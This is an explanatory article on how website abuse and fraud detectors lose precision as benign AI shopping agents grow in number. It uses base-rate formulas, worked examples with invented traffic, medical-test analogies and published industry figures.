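# How abuse detectors degrade as benign automated traffic becomes common

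## What abuse detectors do and how much benign automation they now see

An abuse detector is a set of rules or a statistical model that scores the sessions, accounts or payments on a website and flags some of them as likely abuse. Retailers, banks, airlines and social networks use them to catch people who test stolen card numbers at checkout, break into accounts with leaked passwords, buy up tickets with scripts or open thousands of fake accounts.

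Engineers built most of these systems when nearly every legitimate customer was a person at a browser. Abusers needed software to work at scale, so signs of automation were good evidence of abuse. AI agents have weakened that evidence. Products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent open a shop's pages, fill in the forms and pay on a customer's instruction. A benign agent is software of this kind that acts for a legitimate user and does nothing the site forbids. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026), written for HUMAN Security, a firm that sells bot detection, describes rapid navigation and automated form filling as behaviour that once signalled an attack and is now normal for a shopping agent.

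### From signals to a decision

Abuse detectors use several kinds of signals. Address reputation covers who owns the visitor's internet address, such as a home broadband provider or a data centre, and whether abuse has come from it before. A browser fingerprint combines details such as the browser's version, fonts, screen size and graphics hardware; some combinations seldom occur unless a program controls the browser. Behavioural signals include mouse paths, typing rhythm and the time between pages. Account and payment history includes the age of the account, its earlier orders and disputes, and the number of cards tried on one device.

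Most signals are weak on their own. Take the type of device. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a compilation of public data from the network company Cloudflare, puts desktop devices at 87% of automated requests in July 2026 and 45% of human ones. Learning that a visitor is on a desktop therefore roughly doubles the odds that the visitor is automated. (Even that may flatter the signal, since Cloudflare's own detector sorted the visitors and may have used the device as a clue.)

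The detector combines many such clues into one score. In a rule system, an analyst assigns points by hand to clues such as a data-centre address or a long form filled in within half a second. In a machine-learning system, engineers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, and the model scores new cases by how closely they resemble past abuse. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any case that scores above it. The system then blocks the request, shows a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, or sends the case to a human reviewer. Many operators set two thresholds, so that middling scores lead to a challenge and the highest scores lead to a block.

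Website bot management scores single requests or sessions and has milliseconds to act. The visitor has often not logged in, so the score depends mostly on the address and the fingerprint. These systems typically target scraping, the bulk copying of a site's content or prices, and credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries leaked passwords at the login page. A middling score usually triggers a challenge that people pass and scripts fail, which can wrongly block a customer who uses software to browse.

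Payment fraud systems score each attempted purchase at about the time the shop asks the card issuer to approve it. The score is based on signals such as order size, any mismatch between billing and delivery addresses, the number of cards the device has tried that day and the speed of the checkout. The shop can approve the payment, ask for extra proof such as a code from the bank, hold the order for review or decline it. It learns about missed fraud weeks or months later, when the cardholder disputes the charge.

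Account abuse systems track an account over a longer period, from sign-up through logins, password resets and the use of promotions. They treat it as suspicious when many accounts share one device, or when a login from a new country is followed immediately by a change of email address. The operator may lock the account, limit what it can do or demand proof of identity. There are too many cases to review each one by hand. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports an average of 402,000 post-login attempts to compromise accounts per customer organisation in 2025.

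In all three settings, many of the strongest signals are evidence of automation. The further inference that the activity is abusive is only as reliable as the assumption that legitimate customers seldom use automation.

### The outcomes of a flag decision

Each case is either abusive or benign, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four outcomes.

| | The case is abusive | The case is benign |
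|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive: the detector catches the abuse | False positive: a legitimate customer meets a block, a challenge or a delay |
| Not flagged | False negative: the abuse goes through | True negative: the customer notices nothing |

These counts determine four rates. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are abusive. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of abusive cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that the detector flags, which equals one minus what medical researchers call specificity. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive.

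People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, because both concern wrongly flagged customers. The false positive rate, from the right-hand column of the table, is the share of legitimate customers that the site flags. Precision, from the top row, is the share of flagged customers who are actually abusive. If abuse is rare enough, a detector that flags only one legitimate customer in a hundred can still be wrong about most of its flags.

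The false positive rate is an average over all benign traffic. When almost all of that traffic came from people, a single rate described it well. Now that it includes benign agents, the rate can change with the mix of people and agents, even if the detector and threshold stay the same.

Fingerprint, a company that sells device identification, surveyed 300 leaders in US financial services in the summer of 2026. Of these, 40% said their main fear was losing customers by blocking legitimate AI assistants (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*).

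### What counts as benign

Whether a detector has classified an automated visitor correctly depends mostly on the site's own policy. If a shop refuses all agents, blocking one is a true positive because the agent broke a rule. The block may lose the shop a sale, but that loss results from the policy, and adjusting the detector won't recover it. At a competitor that welcomes agents, blocking the same agent on the same errand is a false positive.

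Legality does not determine whether automation is abusive either. A company that copies a shop's public prices every hour may be breaking no law, but the shop can reasonably count this as abuse because it uses up server capacity and helps a rival undercut the shop. Another site might count the same scraper as benign because it wants to appear in price comparisons.

Published statistics seldom separate traffic blocked as malicious from traffic blocked by site policy. Cloudflare (2025) reported that it had stopped or challenged 6% of the traffic on its network that year "either as potentially malicious or for customer-defined reasons", but did not split the figure. It also found that in robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors what they may read, sites fully banned AI crawlers by name more often than any other visitors. Refusals seem to have become much more common since. TechnologyChecker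 found that 36% of crawler requests in July 2026 returned a 4xx error, up from 14% a year earlier. These errors include missing pages as well as refusals, but a sudden loss of pages across the web is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

A site's policy determines which traffic counts as abuse, so a policy change can move traffic from abusive to legitimate, or the reverse, while the traffic itself stays the same. Suppose a site forbids agents in August and admits them from September 1. The prevalence of abuse falls that day because agent visits now count as legitimate. The false positive rate rises if the detector flags agents more often than it flags people. Anyone auditing a detector across such a date has to label each session by the policy in force at the time, and so needs a dated record of the policy as well as the logs.

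Some conduct, such as fraud, is abuse under any policy, and the difficulty is finding evidence of it. According to HUMAN Security's report, an agent that moves quickly through product pages and completes a checkout behaves the same way whether it is a shopping assistant or a fraud operation. In the same report, the rates of benign and malicious automation across all the interactions analysed are within half of one percent of each other. If both rates are large, they are nearly equal, but the gap could also be between 0.5% and 1%, which would make one kind of automation twice as common as the other.

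### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

"Bot" means any automated visitor, and bots do very different things. A crawler reads pages in bulk to build a search index or collect training data for AI models. A fetcher requests a page for an AI assistant when a user asks a question that the page may answer. A browser agent also clicks, types, logs in and pays.

One company may run all of these. Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic for large companies, traced the volume from OpenAI to a set of training crawlers, search bots, page fetchers and the ChatGPT agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each give their bots for training, search and user requests separate names, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, explained, so a site owner can admit one and refuse another. Those controls do not reach an agent that browses through a regular browser without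 using a bot's name. (Some agents now sign their requests cryptographically, and some impostors borrow the names of well-known bots.)

Muse is the clearest case. Each user's agent runs in a browser on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. DataDome, another seller of bot detection, sampled Muse's traffic and found that 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, Pogorelec reported. The traffic nevertheless followed the daily pattern of human use rather than that of a scheduled crawl. In the same sample, 8.9% of requests reached sensitive places such as logins, payments, carts and forms, and 81% of those went to forms.

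Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts the orders that agents placed with the fraud-prevention firm's merchants around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and separates them by route. ChatGPT and Google mostly use commerce protocols, through which the shop provides a checkout built for agents. Muse, Grok and ChatGPT Agent use the shop's ordinary pages as a customer would. The share of agent orders placed through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. The growth has therefore come through the pages where bot detectors look for automation, and Forter warns merchants that blanket challenges on automated browsers turn these customers away.

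Crawlers have also started to send POST requests, which submit something to a site, such as a login or an item for the cart, instead of only requesting pages with GET requests. Zorz (2026) reports in *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* that Akamai has seen verified AI crawlers send POST requests at high frequency, 44.8% of them to e-commerce sites. Akamai did not say which actions these requests performed when Zorz asked, so a retailer has to find that out from its own logs.

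### How much traffic is automated

Most traffic figures come from firms that sell bot detection or fraud prevention. These firms have the best view of the traffic, but they also benefit commercially when it looks alarming. Their counts come from their own detectors, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human.

The best-known figure comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people online, and Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, gave the split as 57.5% to 42.5%. That split counts only requests for HTML pages, the files that hold a page's text and structure, according to *Worldwide Overview* on Cloudflare Radar, the company's public dashboard. A person's browser then requests images, scripts and fonts, often dozens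 of them, while a crawler may request only the HTML. By TechnologyChecker's figures, bots made up 34.8% of all requests on the same network in the same month. In the third quarter of 2026 they made up 35.5%.

June 2026 was not much of a turning point either. According to PPC Land's coverage of Cloudflare's review of 2025, people made 43.5% of HTML requests, one percentage point more than that June. Non-AI bots made 47.9%, AI bots made 4.2%, and Googlebot, which crawls for both search and AI training, made another 4.5%.

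Estimates of bot traffic differ between networks. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares Cloudflare's figure with the 53% reported by the French security group Thales, and quotes an analyst who explained that no provider sees the whole web and no standard measure exists. Thales classed 40% of all traffic as "bad bots", according to eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise*. Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, counted bots at about 29% of requests in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fastly report finds bot traffic now makes up nearly a third* (2025). Each firm measures its own customers' traffic and applies its own test for a bot, so the 24-point gap between Thales and Fastly doesn't show that either miscounted.

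Request counts are also a poor measure of visitor numbers. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, research engineer Sandi Besen pointed out that one question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches. Changes in how traffic is classified can also alter the measured bot share. Cloudflare's daily bot share rose from about 33% to nearly 40% within September 2026, and TechnologyChecker thought this was probably due to a change in classification.

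A change in the mix of traffic can make detection statistics misleading even when the classification stays the same. Cloudflare checks login attempts for passwords known to have leaked, and the share that failed this check fell from 55% in June 2026 to 20% in September. Over the same months, the automated share of the logins that Cloudflare inspected fell from 87% to 52%. A smaller share of bots lowers the share of stolen passwords, so the drop in failures does not necessarily mean that credential stuffing collapsed.

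### How much of it acts

Reported growth rates for agents are enormous, but they don't show what share of total traffic or orders comes from agents. HUMAN Security measured a 7,851% rise in agent traffic in 2025, about eightyfold, from what it called a very low base. In October, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the security firm Cheq had recorded a hundredfold surge. *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reported that HUMAN saw a 150-fold increase for Cyber Week. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season, but it counted completed purchases, while Cheq and HUMAN counted traffic. As a hypothetical example, a 197-fold rise would bring agents to about 0.2% of orders if they had placed one in 100,000 a year earlier, or about 2% if they had placed one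 in 10,000.

Agents account for a small share of traffic in the available measurements. They made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic on HUMAN's network in December 2025, against 74% for training crawlers and 24% for scrapers that feed AI products with fresh information. AI-driven traffic is itself only part of all automated traffic.

DataDome's figures for the third quarter of 2026 support the same conclusion. What DataDome calls "AI agent traffic" came to nearly 25 billion requests, up 41.5% from the previous quarter, but it includes crawlers, and two Meta crawlers account for half of it. Software that takes actions is in a separate category, agentic browsers, which sent 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. ChatGPT's cloud browser sent 27.4 million of the September requests, and Muse sent 19.5 million in only nine days, according to Abu-Fadel. If September carried a third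 of the quarter's 25 billion requests, agentic browsers made up about 0.7% of that month's AI traffic.

Agentic browsers' share of DataDome's AI requests has probably risen since. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN counted 2.6 times as much agent traffic in October as in September, and about eight times as much as in August. If agentic browser traffic grew at HUMAN's October rate and crawler traffic stayed constant, the share would be around 2%.

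A detector's operator cares more about how much of the traffic reaching the detector is automated than about how much of the whole network's traffic is. A crawler may read thousands of pages and never open the checkout, so agents will make up a far larger share of payment attempts than of page requests. Agents are also concentrated in certain industries, with retail and e-commerce receiving 46.6% of agent traffic in HUMAN's 2025 data. In October 2026, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and only 1.9% to checkout pages, though the number of checkout requests roughly doubled that month.

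The mix of agents changes quickly too. In May 2026 Perplexity's Comet browser sent 47% of the agent traffic that HUMAN observed, according to PPC Land. By October Comet's share was 3.6%, and Muse, which did not exist in May, had 59%. DataDome put Muse at 33% of agentic browser traffic in September, while HUMAN's early count put it at 72% of daily agent requests, but the two measurements covered different periods and sites. By autumn, a detector tuned in the spring to recognise the common agents would have been handling a largely different set.

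Abuse has been growing along with benign automation. Between July 2025 and June 2026, malicious bot traffic on DataDome's network, which covers more than 75,000 customer sites, rose by 124%, while AI-related traffic rose by 82.3% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *DataDome says bad bot traffic jumped 124%*). An operator who sees more benign agents in the logs therefore cannot assume that the prevalence of abuse has fallen.

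## Calculating precision, false positives and queue size

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common abuse is, how much of it the detector catches, and how often it flags benign cases by mistake. With these three rates and the total number of cases, a team can calculate both precision and the number of flags before reviewing any cases.

In this invented example, a retail site gets 1,000,000 sessions a day. Abusers account for 10,000 of them, so prevalence is 1%. The detector has a recall of 90%, so it catches 9,000 abusive sessions. The other 990,000 sessions belong to human customers, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or 4,950. That makes 13,950 flags a day, of which 9,000 are correct, for a precision of 64.5%.

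### The formula and its odds form

The same steps work for any site. Let π stand for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N cases, πN are abusive and the detector flags πrN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are benign and the detector flags (1 − π)fN of those. The number of flags is the sum of the two:

flags = N × (πr + (1 − π)f)

Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision:

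precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

N cancels out of the second formula, so two sites with the same three rates have the same precision whatever their size, but the larger one has a longer queue. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula in medical terms.

A second version is easier to reason with. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing correct flags by wrong flags gives the odds that a flag is correct:

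odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × r/f

The first factor is the odds of abuse before the detector runs. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the detector flags an abusive case than a benign one. On the invented site, the odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.005, or 180, so the site gets 180/99, or about 1.82, correct flags for every wrong one. Precision is therefore 1.82/2.82, or 64.5%, the same as before.

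Halving recall and doubling the false positive rate reduce these odds equally, but the false positive rate has far more room for improvement. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift the site's precision only to 66.9%, while halving the false positive rate would lift it to 78.4%.

### Axelsson's argument about rare attacks

The best-known version of this argument in computer security is from Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Axelsson argued that false alarms limit intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers for break-ins, more than their ability to recognise attacks does. He began with a medical example in which a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives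 among the healthy far outnumber the real cases. Most people guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then assumed a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 of the million records relate to an attack, a prevalence of 0.002%. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. With a recall of 70%, which he thought more realistic, it is 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even if the system catches every attack.

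Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the installation has 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces about 100 false alarms a day, against at most two real ones. One security officer, who probably has other duties, has to deal with them. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he drew on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device whose alarms were wrong half the time, and that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to check.

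The 2000 journal version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared the 1-in-100,000 requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only roughly one in ten to one in a thousand of their alarms would be genuine. A few came close to the requirement, including the best system in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA.

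Axelsson acknowledged that his assumed numbers were guesses, and a site with more attacks can tolerate a higher false positive rate. If abuse is 1% of traffic, as on the invented retail site, a false positive rate of 0.5% still gives usable precision, although it is 500 times Axelsson's limit. As Axelsson argued, an operator still has to judge the false positive rate against the prevalence of abuse.

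The DARPA evaluators gave the detectors new attacks between training and testing, but Axelsson suspected that they had left the benign background traffic much the same. That would favour a detector with too narrow a model of normal behaviour, since the test would not expose it to unfamiliar but harmless activity. In the 1999 paper he also warned designers against any rule with even a remote chance of firing on benign activity, including activity nobody knew of when the rule was written. The rule that adds points for filling in a long form within half a second met that standard when only scripts did it, but it no longer does now that benign agents do it too.

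Even Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. He defines it as the false positive rate, but when he calls a false alarm rate of 50% intolerable, he means that half the alarms are false, which is a precision of 50%. An auditor who reads that a vendor's detector has a "false positive rate of 2%" should therefore ask whether that is 2% of benign events or 2% of alarms.

The prevalence, recall and false positive rate in the formula must also count the same thing, whether requests, sessions or accounts. Suppose a detector scores every request, wrongly flags 0.01% of benign ones, and makes its errors independently. A customer who sends 50 requests in a session then has about a 0.5% chance of at least one wrong flag, and an agent that sends 200 has about a 2% chance. Real errors cluster within sessions, because an odd browser fingerprint appears on every request, so the true session rates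 would be lower.

### A cancer test with a similar prevalence

Medical screening data allow a check with measured numbers instead of assumed ones. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a blood test for many cancers at once in adults aged 50 or over with no suspicion of cancer. Several of the researchers work for GRAIL, which makes the test. They followed 32,007 people for 12 months, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 440, a prevalence of 1.4%.

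The test was positive for 173 of the 440 people with cancer and 114 of the 31,567 without it. Recall was 39.3%, the false positive rate 0.36% and precision 60.3%. The odds of cancer before the test were 440 to 31,567, or about 0.0139, and the likelihood ratio was 108.9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.52 after a positive test, the same as 173 divided by 114.

Most of a test's positives can thus be correct even if it misses three cancers in five, because it so rarely flags a healthy person. An earlier study, PATHFINDER, had a false positive rate of 0.9% and a precision of 38.0%, according to *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence*. With that false positive rate and its own prevalence and recall, the newer study would have had a precision of 37.8%. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the two studies may also differ in prevalence and recall,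 but a rise of about half a percentage point in the false positive rate is enough to explain a fall in precision from 60% to 38%.

### Stripe's published figures

Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's 2023 account of the company's fraud detector, Radar, reports that about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. With prevalence and the false positive rate both at 0.001, precision is almost exactly r/(r + 1), where r is recall. The account gives no figure for recall, so any estimate of precision has to assume one.

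If Radar's recall were 90%, then 47% of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent. At 50% recall, 33% would be. Even if Radar caught every fraudulent payment, its precision would be only about 50%, because it would block about one legitimate payment for each fraudulent one.

Outsiders can't easily tell what recall to assume. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says that Stripe monitors Radar's recall but doesn't give a figure. Stripe has published rough ranges for a different product, its fraud tools for card issuers, on a page now marked as deprecated. The setting that puts most weight on preventing fraud catches 25–30% of it at a precision of 10–15%, and the setting that puts most weight on approvals catches 10–15% at a precision of 25–30%. Issuers see different transactions from merchants, so these ranges don't transfer directly, but they make a recall of 90% look optimistic. At a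 recall of 30%, Radar's precision would be 23%.

Radar's precision would be much higher if the 1-in-1,000 figure counts only fraud that got through. Prevalence in the formula has to cover every attempted payment, including those that the detector stops. In that case, if Radar catches 90% of fraudulent attempts, about 1% of attempted payments were fraudulent and precision is about 90%. The engineer's wording suggests that the figure covers all payments, but it does not rule out this reading. Anyone who compares vendors' fraud rates should find out whether each vendor measured them before or after blocking.

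A newer guide for merchants, Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, gives a harsher hypothetical example. If 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and the system blocks 1.0% of legitimate ones, it blocks ten times as many honest customers as fraudsters. That ratio holds only if the system catches all the fraud; at 50% recall, it would be twenty to one.

### Adding agents and replacing people

So far, every benign session on the invented site has come from a person. Benign agents can change the site's traffic in two ways.

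In Case A, 300,000 agent sessions a day arrive on top of the existing traffic, and the detector flags them at the same 0.5% rate as people, which adds 1,500 false positives. The detector still catches 9,000 abusive sessions, so the queue grows from 13,950 to 15,450 and precision falls from 64.5% to 58.3%. Prevalence also falls, from 1% to 0.77%, because total traffic grows while the amount of abuse stays the same.

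In Case B, 300,000 of the human sessions become agent sessions because customers start using software to shop for them. The total stays at 1,000,000 and prevalence stays at 1%, but the detector treats signs of automation as suspicious and flags 20% of the agent sessions. The remaining 690,000 benign human sessions produce 3,450 false positives, and the 300,000 agent sessions produce 60,000. The queue is 72,450 and precision is 12.4%.

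| | Before agents | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 0.77% | 1% |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| False positives from people | 4,950 | 4,950 | 3,450 |
| False positives from agents | 0 | 1,500 | 60,000 |
| Flags in total | 13,950 | 15,450 | 72,450 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 58.3% | 12.4% |
| Flags per abusive session caught | 1.55 | 1.72 | 8.05 |

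If reviewers look at every flag, the last row measures the work needed to find one abusive session. That work rises by about a tenth in Case A and more than fivefold in Case B.

The odds form separates the two effects. In Case A, dilution lowers the odds of abuse from 1:99 to 1:129 and leaves the likelihood ratio at 180. In Case B, the composition of benign traffic changes. The odds of abuse stay at 1:99, but the likelihood ratio falls from 180 to 14 because the benign class now contains many sessions that look like abuse to the detector.

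Precision falls mainly because the detector flags 20% of agent sessions, and it matters little whether those sessions add to human traffic or replace it. If the 300,000 agent sessions in Case B were added to the human traffic, precision would be 12.2% instead of 12.4%. If agents were flagged at the human rate of 0.5%, the site would need 810,000 additional agent sessions before half its flags were wrong. At 20%, it would need only about 21,000, whether they were new or replaced human ones. An agent share that looks negligible in a traffic report can therefore already affect the review team.

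Dilution also assumes that the amount of abuse stays constant. If abuse in Case A had grown in the same proportion as benign traffic, the odds of abuse would not have changed and precision would have stayed at 64.5%. Under composition change, abuse would have to grow enormously to restore precision, which would not be an improvement.

Case B is also easy to miss. Recall is still 90%, and the detector flags people at the same rate as before. An engineer who retests it on last year's labelled sessions, nearly all of them human, will get the same results as last year. A stable prevalence doesn't rule out the problem either.

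### The blended false positive rate

The formula for precision still holds in Case B, but f is now an average over two kinds of benign visitor. Write a for the share of benign traffic that comes from agents, f_h for the false positive rate among people and f_a for the rate among agents. Out of B benign sessions, (1 − a)B are human and produce (1 − a)B × f_h false positives, and aB are agents and produce aB × f_a. Adding the two and dividing by B gives the blended false positive rate:

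f = (1 − a)f_h + a·f_a

In Case B, a is 300,000 out of 990,000, or 30.3%, because it is a share of benign sessions, not of all sessions. The blended rate is 0.697 × 0.5% + 0.303 × 20% = 6.41%, almost thirteen times the old rate of 0.5%.

The formula can also be written as f = f_h + a(f_a − f_h), so the agents' effect depends on their share multiplied by the gap between the two rates. A small share of agents can therefore raise f as much as a large share if the gap is wider. The next table gives the invented site's precision when agents replace people, for different numbers of agents and different rates of flagging them. In every case, the detector flags people at a rate of 0.5% and catches 9,000 abusive sessions.

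| Agent sessions replacing human ones | Agents flagged at 0.1% | At 2% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 64.7% | 63.8% | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| 50,000 | 65.5% | 61.2% | 55.6% | 38.0% |
| 100,000 | 66.4% | 58.3% | 48.8% | 26.9% |
| 300,000 | 70.6% | 48.8% | 32.8% | 12.4% |

A detector that flags 5% of 100,000 benign agents and one that flags 2% of 300,000 have the same precision, 48.8%, because each produces 4,500 more false positives than it would if those agents were people.

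An operator can rearrange the formula to estimate the agents' false positive rate, f_a = (f − (1 − a)f_h)/a. Suppose the overall false positive rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.8%, agents make up 2% of benign sessions and the rate for people has not changed. The detector must then be flagging 15.5% of the agents, and precision has fallen to 53%. The estimate is fragile because dividing by a share of 2% multiplies any error in the overall rate by 50, so a mistake of 0.1 percentage points moves the answer by five points. Where the logs identify some of the agents, it is better to measure f_a on them directly, though they may not be typical of the agents that nobody has identified.

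All of this treats f_h and f_a as fixed properties of the detector. Medical textbooks make the same simplification. Monaghan and colleagues advise readers to regard sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, and add that features of the population can nevertheless shift them. The blended rate handles one such shift, between people and agents, but each group is itself a mixture. If the customers who hand over their shopping first are those with unusual browsers, the detector will flag the people who remain less than 0.5% of the time. If Muse replaces another agent as the most common one, f_a changes although a does not. (Medical researchers call such a change in error rates with the mix of cases the spectrum effect.)

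### When agents raise precision

The blended rate can also fall. Suppose the 300,000 agents in Case B come through a trusted channel, and the detector flags only 0.1% of them. They produce 300 false positives, where the people they replaced produced 1,500. The queue shrinks to 12,750 and precision rises to 70.6%, with no change to the threshold or the model. The same happens whenever the detector flags agents less often than the people they replace.

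Agents cannot raise precision in this way when their sessions add to the human traffic. The same 300,000 sessions would then add 300 false positives and remove none, and precision would fall to 63.2%. Precision stays the same only if the detector flags none of the added benign sessions.

Higher precision does not guarantee a better detector, because abusers may use the trusted channel too. In the replacement case with 3,750 false positives, precision would stay above its original 64.5% until recall fell to about 68%. As recall approached that level, the site would be missing almost 3,200 abusive sessions a day instead of 1,000, but reviewers would see only a shorter queue with a slightly higher share of real abuse.

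## Which benign agents get flagged, and why

The example assumes that the detector on the invented site flags 20% of agent sessions. On a real site, the rate depends on how closely each agent resembles abuse on the features the detector scores, and an agent may trigger several of these features or none. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, because a test that works well in one group of patients often does worse in another.

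### The spectrum effect

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea that a test's error rates vary between groups of people to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. They noticed that studies covering too narrow a range of sick or healthy people misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

False positives often come from people who have a different condition with similar signs. Doctors measure B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone in the blood, to help diagnose heart failure. Kidney failure can also raise it. Few people with healthy hearts and kidneys will test positive, but more kidney patients without heart failure will, even with the same laboratory and cut-off.

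*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed smear tests from 1,781 women whose true condition doctors had checked by a closer examination. The false positive rate was 6% among women who came for routine screening and 40% among women referred after an earlier abnormal smear. Some of that gap came from the pathologists, who knew each woman's history. When they reread the slides without it and settled disagreements by consensus, the rates were 8% and 23%.

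Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in about a third of which accuracy varied significantly with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Specificity is measured only in people without the disease, so prevalence cannot lower it directly. A more likely explanation is that clinics with many sick patients also see many people with similar conditions.

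Elie and Coste call the variation a spectrum bias when it also changes the likelihood ratio. If recall and the false positive rate rise in the same proportion, the ratio stays the same, and a positive result is as strong evidence as before. The benign agents in Case B lowered the likelihood ratio, so they caused a spectrum bias.

A hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues applies to a team testing its detector on old traffic. A doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The healthy people in that study came from an orthopaedic clinic, so few had the coughs and sore throats that make diagnosis hard. At a prevalence of 10%, the doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be correct. In a second study, of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, so at the same prevalence only 50% of positive results would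 be correct. Benign sessions recorded before agents arrived are like the orthopaedic patients, because few of them look like abuse.

### How researchers recorded agents

Three research groups published measurements of AI agents in 2026. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. Each agent ran 1,000 trials across the three tasks, and 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 human records. Every visitor got a private copy of the site, so they knew who had produced each record. They extracted 418 browser features, such as fonts and screen size, and 50 behavioural features of typing, scrolling and mouse use.

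Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, studied what a server can learn from a visitor's internet address, the opening message of the encrypted connection (the TLS fingerprint) and browser attributes, without watching behaviour. They collected 1,383 visits from six AI agents, older automation tools and their own browsing. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers, using request timing, connection data and behaviour.

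All three groups gave their agents harmless tasks, and none compared them with abusers. Their results therefore show how agents differ from people. We can only infer how closely agents resemble abusers, using the signals that detectors already treat as suspicious.

### Data-centre addresses

Agents that run in their maker's cloud connect from data-centre IP addresses, as scripts on rented servers do and few human customers do. Fayolle and colleagues looked up ChatGPT Agent's addresses in a commercial database, which classed 88% as hosting infrastructure and listed 14% as having a record of abuse. A rule that flags data-centre addresses would therefore catch far more of this agent's visits than a rule based on past abuse.

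Sharing IP addresses can also get benign agents flagged. If an abuser and a hundred shoppers use the same cloud service, the abuser's activity can damage the reputation of addresses that the shoppers' agents will use next.

An agent that runs on the customer's computer uses the customer's internet connection. The database listed none of these agents' addresses as hosting, but this was inevitable because the researchers ran them all on their own network. Addresses don't reveal every cloud agent either. The database listed only 2% of Browser Use's cloud addresses and 1% of Skyvern's as hosting.

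### Missing or uniform device signals

Cloud agents run on nearly identical virtual machines, which makes many customers appear to use the same computer. Wang and colleagues recorded only seven distinct browser fingerprints in 1,000 trials of ChatGPT Agent, while the 56 students produced 57. In both their study and that of Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 by 960 pixel screen. Wang and colleagues also found that it listed only one font, Calibri. Manus listed none.

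An unusual fingerprint makes one session slightly more suspicious. The larger risk is in account abuse systems, where thousands of unrelated customers using the same cloud agent could look like one device with many accounts.

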